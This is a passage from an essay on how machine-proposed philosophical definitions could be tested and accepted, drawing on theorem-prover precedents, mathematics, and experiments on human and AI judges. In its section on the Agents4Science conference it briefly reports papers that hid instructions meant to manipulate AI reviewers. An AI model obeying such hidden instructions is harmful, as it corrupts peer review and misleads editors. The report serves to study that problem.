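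Suppose α is 0.2 and all the even numbers are in fact valuable. The generator gets no credit for a statement already in the literature, and in the worst case half of the listed statements appear there first. A generator that must produce only finitely many trivia, whichever possibility is true, can then cover at most α/2 of the valuable statements, or 10%. One that may produce infinitely many trivia can also cover all the unlisted valuable statements, which makes 1 − α/2, or 90%.

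The theorem doesn't justify flooding reviewers with bad frameworks. The trivia can be as rare as about a thousand in the first million statements, and rarer after that. Li and colleagues also describe a more structured setting in which a generator needs no trivia. And the theorem concerns a generator that tries to cover nearly everything valuable, while someone trying to define deception needs only one good definition. The theorem does give a reason to try some proposals that a model of past taste ranks low.

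### Research ideas on paper and in practice

A framework that looks promising at first may disappoint once people try to use it. The best evidence on how often this happens to machine proposals comes from two studies of research ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts in language processing to rate ideas without knowing whether they came from other experts or from an AI system. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the system wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The raters judged the system's ideas more novel than the human ones.

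The follow-up, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 19 from people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

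| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Within each group, an idea's score on paper was mostly a poor predictor of its later score.

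Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work. They also gave credit for ambitious plans. They praised one AI idea for proposing a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the idea had to replace that study with automatic scoring. Si and colleagues found six such cases, all among the AI ideas, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

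These were ideas for prompting language models, and the AI system is now old, so the size of the drop may not apply to frameworks from current systems. Experts' first impressions were about right for human ideas, except in the overall score, but too generous for the machine's, and that difference probably does carry over. Philosophers learn to judge whether a definition is promising from experience with definitions by people, so they may likewise overrate definitions by machines.

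This also helps explain why Gangloff's results for theorems are so much better. He measured theorems that had already been proved, so most of the work was visible. A new definition is more like an idea on paper, because much of its value depends on work that nobody has done yet.

### A test with dates

Since reading a definition says so little about its future, the proposer could instead publish a prediction about how people will use it, with deadlines. For a new definition of deception, the prediction might look like this:

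1. On the day of release, the definition fits on one page. The proposer may amend it at most twice in the next two years.
2. Within one year, three groups with no ties to the proposer obtain results that depend on the definition.
3. Within two years, people use it to solve at least two of ten older problems that an independent panel chose before seeing it.

The length limit is there to stop the proposer from adding a clause for each new counterexample, as the models did in Drucker and Mahowald's game, not because short definitions are better. Gangloff's results give little reason to believe they are. A passing citation shouldn't satisfy the second condition. The panel should ask whether the result would still hold if someone replaced the definition with an older one.

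The problems used for the third condition need to be about deception itself. Otherwise a definition could meet the condition by being useful for something else, as differential privacy was when researchers applied it to false conclusions in data analysis. One problem would be to distinguish a model that deceives its user from one that is playing a part. Another would be to explain why Smith and colleagues' dog, which whines at the door to be let out, doesn't clearly deceive its owner.

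A pass is informative only if bad definitions rarely pass. To check this, the panel could put rival definitions through the same test, including an existing human one and a decoy altered to define a different concept. Volunteer groups could each receive one of these definitions at random, without knowing where it came from.

Suppose that 30% of good frameworks and 5% of bad ones would pass within two years. If a framework had a 5% chance of being good beforehand, a pass would raise that to 24%, because the likelihood ratio is 6. A failure would lower it only to about 4%, because the ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. A pass is therefore a good reason to do more work on a framework, even though a failure is little reason to abandon it. The concept of common knowledge would probably have failed, since Aumann's theorem came seven years after Lewis's book.

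### Could AI researchers shorten the wait?

Gangloff suggests that a system exploring mathematics could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. AI systems might supply much of that use themselves. At the computing cost OpenAI reported for its October results, they could make thousands of attempts to use a new definition in a month.

A sensible trial would give many copies of a system the same problems and the same amount of computation. Some copies would receive the new definition, some a rival and some neither. If the copies with the new definition solved more problems, that would be some evidence that it is fruitful. The comparison is necessary because a strong system will solve many problems whatever definition it has.

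That strength could also hide a good definition's value. A system that can handle cumbersome proofs, such as Yemini and Cohen's for the two generals problem, might do equally well with and without the definition of common knowledge. The trial would then find no benefit, even though the definition would help people understand the result better. The trial should therefore also measure how long the proofs are, and whether people given the definition can follow them or find their own.

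However fast AI systems worked, they could not supply some kinds of use. Copies of one model share the same habits, so they are a poor substitute for the outside disciplines that rediscovered most of the neglected papers Ke and colleagues studied. Telling some copies to work as economists or biologists might help a little. A definition of deception also has to hold up against people who gain from getting around it, such as advertisers, and they may take years to find its gaps.

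Problems that nobody has yet are the hardest to simulate. If a thousand AI researchers had existed in 1977, they could have tried Zachary's network on every open question in the social sciences in a month. They would probably have missed its main use, because the research field that needed it barely existed.

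## Case reports: how machine-originated results came to be accepted

No research community seems to have adopted a philosophical framework whose main idea came from a machine. The closest precedents are smaller. Since the 2000s, some philosophers have tested arguments from metaphysics with automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs from premises people supply. These tests have revealed things the philosophers had missed. Mathematicians have been arguing about computer-assisted proofs for fifty years. The published cases show how a machine's result can gain acceptance, but they are mostly successes, often reported by people who built or ran the software, so they don't show how often this happens.

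### A shorter argument for God's existence

Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is so great that nobody can conceive of anything greater. Such a being must exist, he thought, because otherwise we could conceive of a greater one. In 1991 the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published a formal version with three premises:

1. Of any two things, one is greater than the other.
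2. There is a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater.
3. If that thing doesn't exist, then something conceivable is greater than it.

In premise 2, "there is" also covers things that exist only in thought, so the premise doesn't assume the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that exactly one thing fits the description, and we can call it the greatest conceivable thing.

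Twenty years later Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to a theorem prover called Prover9. According to *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), it found a valid argument with just one such premise, which was premise 3. Studying its proof led them to this version:

1. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist.
2. By premise 3, something conceivable is greater than it.
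3. In the logic they used, nothing can be greater than "the F" unless there is exactly one F. So there is a greatest conceivable thing.
4. That thing fits its own description, so nothing conceivable is greater than it, which contradicts step 2.

Prover9's own proof depended on a bad translation. Prover9's language has no equivalent of "the", so Oppenheimer and Zalta had to paraphrase, and they used one formula for two claims that should have been separate. Paweł Garbacz identified some of the problems in a criticism published in 2012. Oppenheimer and Zalta replaced the translation in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017) and found that Prover9 then needs all three premises. The four-step argument is still valid, but they make clear that Prover9 didn't find it.

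An argument with fewer premises isn't always better. Suppose nothing fits Anselm's description. Then it is true that the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist, but by the rule in step 3 it is false that anything is greater than it, so premise 3 is false. So anyone who accepts premise 3 has already accepted that something fits the description, which premise 2 at least made explicit. Vestrucci (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence*, credits the computer work with exposing this weakness. He also describes a later repair that rewords premise 3: if anything fits the description and doesn't exist, something conceivable is greater than it. This is automatically true if nothing fits, so the argument needs the other two premises again.

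The number of premises went from three to one and back to three, and philosophers gained a clearer view of what was hidden in premise 3. The machine's proof prompted this, but critics and the original authors did the rest of the work, and they haven't finished. In *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022) were still answering objections and refining their version.

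### A missing clause in Gödel's definition

The logician Kurt Gödel left an argument for God's existence in a 1970 manuscript. The argument defines a thing's essence as a property that entails all of the thing's properties. In 2013 a theorem prover called LEO-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's axioms and definitions.

1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. It entails every property, because there can be no counterexample. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
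2. Gödel counts a thing as existing necessarily if each of its essences must have an instance, and his axioms imply that there could be such a thing.
3. If there were, something would have to be different from itself.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that the theorem prover LEO-II found a contradiction nobody had noticed in the four decades since the manuscript appeared. They found LEO-II's output hard to understand, and had to reconstruct it in Isabelle, a proof assistant, to produce an explanation other people could follow. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, add that LEO-II reached the crucial property by blind guessing. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) has since derived the contradiction again in a different proof assistant.

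The discovery had little effect on the debate because the logician Dana Scott had already fixed the definition when he transcribed Gödel's notes. He added that a thing must have its own essence, and provers have confirmed that his version is consistent. On a mailing list for logicians, Timothy Chow called the flaw a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied that as far as he knew, nobody had reported it before LEO-II. Both remarks seem right, and they help explain why the result met so little resistance, since accepting it didn't require anyone to give up a view about God.

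Scott's version has another problem, which Jordan Howard Sobel had found by hand and which was confirmed with the provers. Its premises imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened differently. Melvin Fitting avoided this by letting a property count as "positive", a central term in Gödel's argument, only if the same individuals have it in every possible situation. Computer checks confirmed that this repair works. But as Kirchner and colleagues point out, if honesty is positive in this sense, then no honest person could have been dishonest.

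Gödel's definition of essence and Fitting's use of "positive" both depart from the ordinary ideas. The prover detected Gödel's mistake because it led to a contradiction. Fitting's version is consistent, so it took someone who knew what people normally mean by a positive quality to notice the difference.

### A paradox in Zalta's theory

Zalta has spent decades developing a theory of abstract objects, which distinguishes two ways of having a property. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, exemplifies being a detective. Sherlock Holmes only encodes being a detective, meaning that he is one according to the stories, but he exemplifies being a fictional character. According to the theory, for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet that condition.

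This principle can lead to a paradox that philosophers already knew about. Let K be the property of encoding some property without exemplifying it, and let a be the abstract object that encodes only K. If a exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, which must be K, so a doesn't exemplify K. But if a doesn't exemplify K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K.

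Zalta's theory had a grammatical rule that prevented anyone from writing K. While representing the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner found a way around the rule. A phrase of the form "the object such that ..." could contain the forbidden material without breaking the rule, and the phrase could then appear inside an expression for a property. In *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) call this discovery the highlight of their project, and they were still looking for an elegant solution at that point.

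Their 2019 paper describes the revised theory, which allows people to write K but no longer assumes that every such expression picks out a property. Some may not, just as "the largest whole number" picks out no number. The revision also let the theory cover more. For example, its theorem that a proposition is necessarily true if and only if it is true in all possible worlds now applies to propositions about encoding too.

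This is the best of the three precedents for changing a formal framework, because Zalta changed his even though he had reason to defend the old version. But he was also part of the team, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how quickly a philosopher would accept the same result from a stranger. Isabelle made the paradox easier to find, but Kirchner found it and the team devised the solution.

### Two proofs too long to check

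In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a long list. They then used a computer to check, case by case, that no map containing one of those arrangements could be a smallest counterexample.

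Anyone with a computer could rerun the cases, but *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) notes that no individual mathematician could realistically read through them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this challenged common assumptions about what a proof is. Some of the doubt was about whether the proof was correct. Other mathematicians published a shorter computer-assisted proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier later had a proof assistant check a complete formal version, which answered that doubt about as well as anything could. Neither answered the complaint that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough. Enayat cites the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who argued that mathematicians value proofs for the methods and connections in them as well as for certifying theorems.

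Thomas Hales had a similar experience with the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. His proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express reports that referees for Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, couldn't certify it as a whole after years of review, so Hales turned to a proof assistant. The formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code, while Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days in 2026. The proofs are very different, but checking has clearly become much faster.

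People supplied the main ideas of both proofs, so these cases are precedents for trusting a machine's checking but not for adopting its concepts. Still, the sceptics reasonably wanted an explanation and a check that didn't depend on trusting the authors, and both demands could apply to any very long proof.

### More proofs than readers

AI systems now write whole proofs, and mathematicians are deciding how to handle them. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages that a solution goes through. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and it becomes part of the definitive theory that students learn. In the last stage, which Tao considers the slowest and probably the most valuable, mathematicians often restate the result more generally and replace its first proof with a better one.

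AI speeds up the early stages most, so Tao expects unread proofs to accumulate before the later stages. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. Tao's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

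He recommends starting from the Leiden Declaration, which a group of mathematicians published in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, trace the sources of ideas and make papers easier to review. It also says that credit and responsibility should remain with people.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposes any use of AI in mathematics. He doubts that many people will want to referee thousands of machine-written papers, and thinks mathematicians learn to understand an argument by writing the paper themselves. He also describes how quickly mathematicians organized that September. More than 100 of them founded the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of Fields medallists published a statement that 8,000 people endorsed, and nine leading mathematicians set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics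 and Artificial Intelligence to guide companies.

Mathematicians have still recognized a machine's achievement. In *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for one proof in OpenAI's October release.

But mathematicians agreed that the famous problems were important long before a machine solved them. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) points out that most papers have to persuade readers that their question and approach are worthwhile. When Lehalle published a paper with Pierre Cardaliaguet, nobody questioned the proofs, and much of the discussion was about whether to split the paper in two. Anyone proposing a new definition would likewise have to persuade readers that it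 is worthwhile, which is much less necessary for a solution to a famous problem.

### Would a definition meet the same conditions?

Acceptance in these cases depended on a claim that people could check, someone to explain and defend it, a community with a use for it and, eventually, people to teach it. A machine's new definition could meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

Software can check that a definition of deception is consistent and that its theorems follow, but, as with Fitting's "positive", that doesn't make the definition faithful. An unfaithful definition is also harder to get rid of than an invalid proof. According to The Indian Express, one sign error invalidated all three of the October proofs that OpenAI withdrew, because two of the papers depended on the third. Critics of an unfaithful definition usually can't point to anything so definite, and its defenders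 can dismiss awkward cases as unimportant.

People could certainly explain and defend a machine's definition, and Tao's rule about giving a talk would be a good starting point, but the speaker might only relay the system's output. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but hasn't learned chess. When an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, Tao published an explanation of the counterexample and disclosed that the explanation reported AI-generated thoughts.

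López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, proposes stricter conditions for joint work by people and machines. Among other things, people on the team must be able to reconstruct the decisive reasoning, find a serious error and test whether the argument carries over to a nearby case. They must also have the authority to stop the release. For a definition, an examination could require the person vouching for it to classify new examples without access to the system and say which clause decides each one. Nobody has tested whether such an examination works. Even if it does, it would show only that the person understands the definition, not that the definition is faithful.

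The explanation would still help critics see where to look. Lehalle wants authors to identify the weak links in a proof (the steps that keep the result from being stronger) and the steps that others could reuse. Someone proposing a definition of deception could similarly say, "We didn't require an intention to mislead, and this is the choice we are least sure of."

Acceptance of a correct result still depends partly on whether anyone has a use for it. Provers have helped produce simplified variants of Gödel's ontological argument, and Benzmüller wrote in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) that philosophers and theologians now needed to investigate them. Zalta, by contrast, had an immediate use for the discovery about his theory, because the theory didn't work without a repair. A definition of deception would have potential users from the start, but as with differential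 privacy, their success with it might depend little on whether it captured the concept.

Teaching comes last, so it can't help a new definition get started, but it can improve one, because people who restate a definition for others sometimes notice what is missing. Scott added his clause to Gödel's definition while transcribing it, decades before anyone reported the contradiction. This is a good reason for people to rewrite a machine's definition in their own words before they adopt it, even if the machine's version is already clear. Tao makes a related point that an awkward passage in a human proof often marks something the author found difficult, and an AI system can polish the passage until readers no longer know where to slow down.

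### The case for and against relying on these precedents

Someone who thinks this history carries over to new frameworks can argue that a result's origin has mattered less than one might expect. LEO-II found its contradiction by blind guessing, and logicians accepted it. A prover working from a faulty translation produced a proof that led Oppenheimer and Zalta to a valid argument. People judged each result once they could follow it, and they could judge a definition the same way.

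The machines in these cases mostly worked out what followed from definitions that people had written. Finding a fault in a definition is close to improving it, but LEO-II didn't propose Scott's clause, and Isabelle didn't propose the new version of Zalta's theory. Today's language models can propose definitions, so the older systems' limits needn't apply to them. But while these cases are good evidence that philosophers will accept a machine's finding that a theory contains a contradiction or a hidden assumption, they are only weak evidence that philosophers would accept a machine's account of what a concept means.

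Another difference is that Hales's referees could spend years on one proof. Suppose 50 specialists each have 40 hours a year to review a system's definitions, and a careful review takes 20 hours. Together they can review 100 definitions a year, and the system could produce that many in an afternoon. Lehalle reports that several journals have already stopped evaluating new manuscripts because of automated submissions.

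Automatic screening would help, and Tao thinks journals could use it to sort submissions, though not to replace human referees. Requiring a person to vouch for each definition would probably help more, because someone who has to spend a week learning a definition well enough to defend it can't propose a hundred of them.

Machines also lack a track record with definitions. Philosophers studied Gödel's argument for decades even though his original axioms were inconsistent, and they would hardly have done so for an unknown author. A system's many correct proofs give some reason to trust its proofs, but little reason to trust its judgment of concepts.

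In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level problems, mathematicians contributed ten problems whose solutions they had never posted online. For seven of them, referees passed a solution from at least one system. Weinreich objects that the AI companies funded the project, which is a fair concern about its independence. Philosophers could build a more relevant record by copying the design and giving a system a question for which they have finished a definition but not yet published it. Even if the system's definition matched theirs, they would need to judge both on new examples, because their own might not capture the concept.

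Developers also replace their models every few months, and models change more between versions than a human philosopher does in that time, so one version's track record is weaker evidence about the next. Readers will therefore probably rely on the track record of whoever vouches for the first few machine-made definitions, as they did when Zalta reported a paradox in his own theory.

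## Experiments on judges: would people recognize a good machine proposal, and reject a bad one?

Readers may reject a good definition because a machine wrote it, or accept a bad one from a machine because it reads well. Nobody seems to have tested for either mistake with philosophical definitions, but there are experiments with philosophical answers, ethical advice, scientific papers and political arguments.

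### Picking out Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without discarding any. For each question, 425 people tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

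When asked to pick Dennett's answer from a set that also included the model's, experts on his work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, so someone who recognized his answer only 39% of the time, and otherwise guessed, would have done as well as the experts. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

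The participants were only trying to identify the author, so an expert who mistook a machine's answer for Dennett's might still have found a flaw in it if asked to look for one. But GPT-3 reasoned poorly by today's standards, and experts still mistook its answers for his about half the time, so sounding like a good philosopher is weak evidence of having a good idea.

### Moral advice without a byline

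Later studies tested which text people thought was better. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes one by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In it, 900 people recruited online rated advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper's ethics column, and from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder adds that the study covered 50 dilemmas and that the two sets of advice did not differ significantly in nuance.

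The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. The same objection applies to definitions. Halpern's verdict that neither the lightning nor the arsonist alone caused the forest fire looks wrong until he explains it, so a hurried rater would probably mark it down.

Raters may also have been responding to the writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults who didn't know the sources rated GPT-4's moral judgments above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style.

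Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also consulted an expert panel of academics and clergy. The 11 experts who directly compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. With so few experts, the result is compatible with a clear preference for either source, but it makes it unlikely that experts find such advice obviously worse.

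### What a label changes

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of advice affects how people judge it. They divided 642 laypeople into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to hear from an AI system in 27.4% of cases. The second read both pieces of advice with their sources and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third read the same advice without the sources and chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

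So the labels lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points. Some of that drop may reflect respect for the human expert, whom the labels also identified, rather than distrust of the AI. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because the first group answered a different question, about whom they would like advice from.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) tested material closer to scholarship by having researchers edit scientific abstracts. Some of them knew whether a person or an AI system had written the original. Knowing that an AI system had written it slightly lowered their confidence in the abstract.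 Among the editors who knew the source, 77% of the AI-written abstracts and 74% of the human ones were good enough for acceptance after editing, but the difference was not significant.

The most relevant study used AI systems as judges. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and changed only each paper's statement on AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated each version from 0 to 10. For papers disclosing AI help with the writing, the code or the research, no reviewer's ratings differed significantly from those for a paper that used no AI.

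The results changed when the statement said that AI had done the research itself. In one version, an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, while the authors reviewed each step. Three of the six reviewers rated these papers significantly lower. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, rated them 0.48 points lower when asked only for a rating. When the statement said that AI had done everything, all six gave lower ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points depending on the reviewer and whether it wrote a review first. That was also the only statement disclosing AI use in which the authors didn't accept responsibility for the paper, which may explain part of the drop.

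Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that one AI reviewer rates highest. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosing the agent's work raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points among papers that would otherwise have been accepted. A machine-originated definition would fall into the penalized categories, because the machine supplies the main idea.

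Whether people would react the same way is unknown. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They do cite an analysis of real peer review in which people gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong papers that did. They also mention disagreement between reviewers as a larger source of wrong rejections. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees, and each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted, so a good machine definition could easily be rejected for reasons unrelated to its origin.

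Marking down a machine's work may be reasonable. If one in twenty of a system's definitions is faithful, compared with one in five of a philosopher's, a reader who knows the source should start out more doubtful. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should make a reviewer check the work more closely, whereas their AI reviewers lowered the rating without checking the code or the data. If judges mark a definition down because it came from a machine, and whoever uses their verdict also starts from the low odds for machines, the definition's origin is counted against it twice. It is cleaner for judges to assess the definition without knowing where it came from, and for someone else to add the starting odds.

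### Being talked into it

Judges are more likely to make the opposite mistake, accepting a bad proposal, if the proposer is good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

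The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research on them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than it did. In a separate experiment, also measured against an unrelated chat, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

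The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

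Acceptance is weaker evidence that a definition is faithful if the system can persuade reviewers either way. Suppose that reviewers on their own would accept 60% of faithful definitions and 20% of unfaithful ones, so that acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that the system, when allowed to argue its case, wins over half of the reviewers who would have said no, whether or not the definition is faithful. Reviewers then accept 80% of faithful definitions and 60% of unfaithful ones, and the ratio falls to 1.3. One half is a plausible guess, because 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

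Philosophers assessing a definition would be harder to persuade than members of the public discussing a policy, because they can take weeks, consult colleagues and look for counterexamples. But knowledge may not protect them much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help either, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that it didn't make them less persuasive.

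When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A journal could therefore ask its reviewers for a second verdict after half a year. A reviewer convinced by good reasons might have forgotten those too, but could look them up again and decide without the system's 300-word replies.

### Rules for authors, and a conference for machines

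In 2023 both the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, and the preprint server arXiv ruled out AI tools as authors, because authors must take responsibility for their papers. So a paper that presents a machine's definition must have a human author. Conferences increasingly ask authors to disclose how they used AI, and from 2027 every ICLR paper must have a section on this.

Such rules work only if people follow them. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. If admitting that the main idea came from a machine makes a paper less likely to be accepted, authors have a reason to say the machine only helped with the writing. Historians would then struggle to tell which definitions came from machines, and nobody could work out how often a system's ideas succeed.

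Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, tried the reverse. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. An AI system had to be the first author of each paper, and people could be co-authors. Three language models reviewed the 253 complete submissions. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 went on to a human expert, who didn't see the models' reviews, and the organizers accepted 48.

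The models caught real errors, such as a figure in the text that didn't match the table. They also applied different standards. GPT-5's average score was 2.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.2. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the results that worked. On the 79 papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by 2.7 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.9. An automatic check found that two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the reviewers.

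People read only the papers that the models had already passed, so the organizers can't tell how many good ones the models rejected. That would matter a great deal for unusual definitions, which a model may score low because they are unfamiliar. Other evidence also counts against letting models do the first sorting alone. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large conferences, and found that the ratings in reviews written entirely by a language model are too close together to separate good papers from bad. In the counterexample game, the model accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did. A journal that has to use models for sorting should at least send a random sample of the rejects to human readers.

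### A review procedure

Suppose a journal wants to assess ten definitions of deception that an AI system proposed. An editor could mix them with definitions by people and rewrite all of them in the same one-page format, so that neither byline nor style reveals the source. The proposers should check that the rewriting hasn't changed the meaning. At the end, the judges guess which definitions came from a machine. If they do much better than chance, the rewriting didn't hide the source. The editor could also tell a random half of the judges the true source, which would be the missing experiment on human reviewers.

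The judges shouldn't talk to the system directly, but they can send it written questions through the editor after recording a first verdict. Limiting the system to short, slow replies wouldn't be enough, because the limited version in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

One group of judges should assess whether a definition fits the ordinary concept, and a different group should assess whether it is useful. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about seven persuasion techniques, and people rated the AI above the fundraisers on all of them. The researchers suspect that a general sense of having been convinced raised every score. Similarly, a judge who has just seen a definition of deception solve a hard problem may be more generous about whether it fits the ordinary concept. The judges of fit should classify new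 cases before they see any definition, and the editor then compares their answers with what each definition implies. The judges of usefulness get a set of problems, some with the definition and some without it, and never say whether it fits the ordinary concept.

The journal should also pay critics to attack every definition. A critic earns a bonus for each counterexample that most of the judges of fit accept, and loses part of the bonus for each one they reject. Without the penalty, critics would earn the most by submitting every counterexample they could think of, and the proposer would waste time fixing faults that don't exist. Critics may use AI systems, which would let them match a machine's volume of argument.

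Finally, the editor should plant definitions with a known fault. For example, the editor could take a good definition of deception and drop the condition that the deceiver doesn't share the false belief, so that the definition also covers honest mistakes. An AI system should argue for each planted definition as persuasively as it can, because if the fakes were clumsy, the experiment would show only that judges reject clumsy work. Judges should know that some definitions are planted, but not how many.

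The share of plants that judges accept is an estimate of P(acceptance | unfaithful), which reviewers otherwise have to guess. The estimate will be too low if real mistakes are subtler than planted ones. The editor also needs a fair number of plants. If judges reject all of 20 plants, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Suppose the rate is 14%, judges accept 70% of faithful definitions, and one in twenty of the system's definitions is faithful. Then an accepted definition has a 21% chance of being faithful. If judges instead reject all of 59 plants, the upper limit falls to 5% and, at that limit, the chance rises to 42%.
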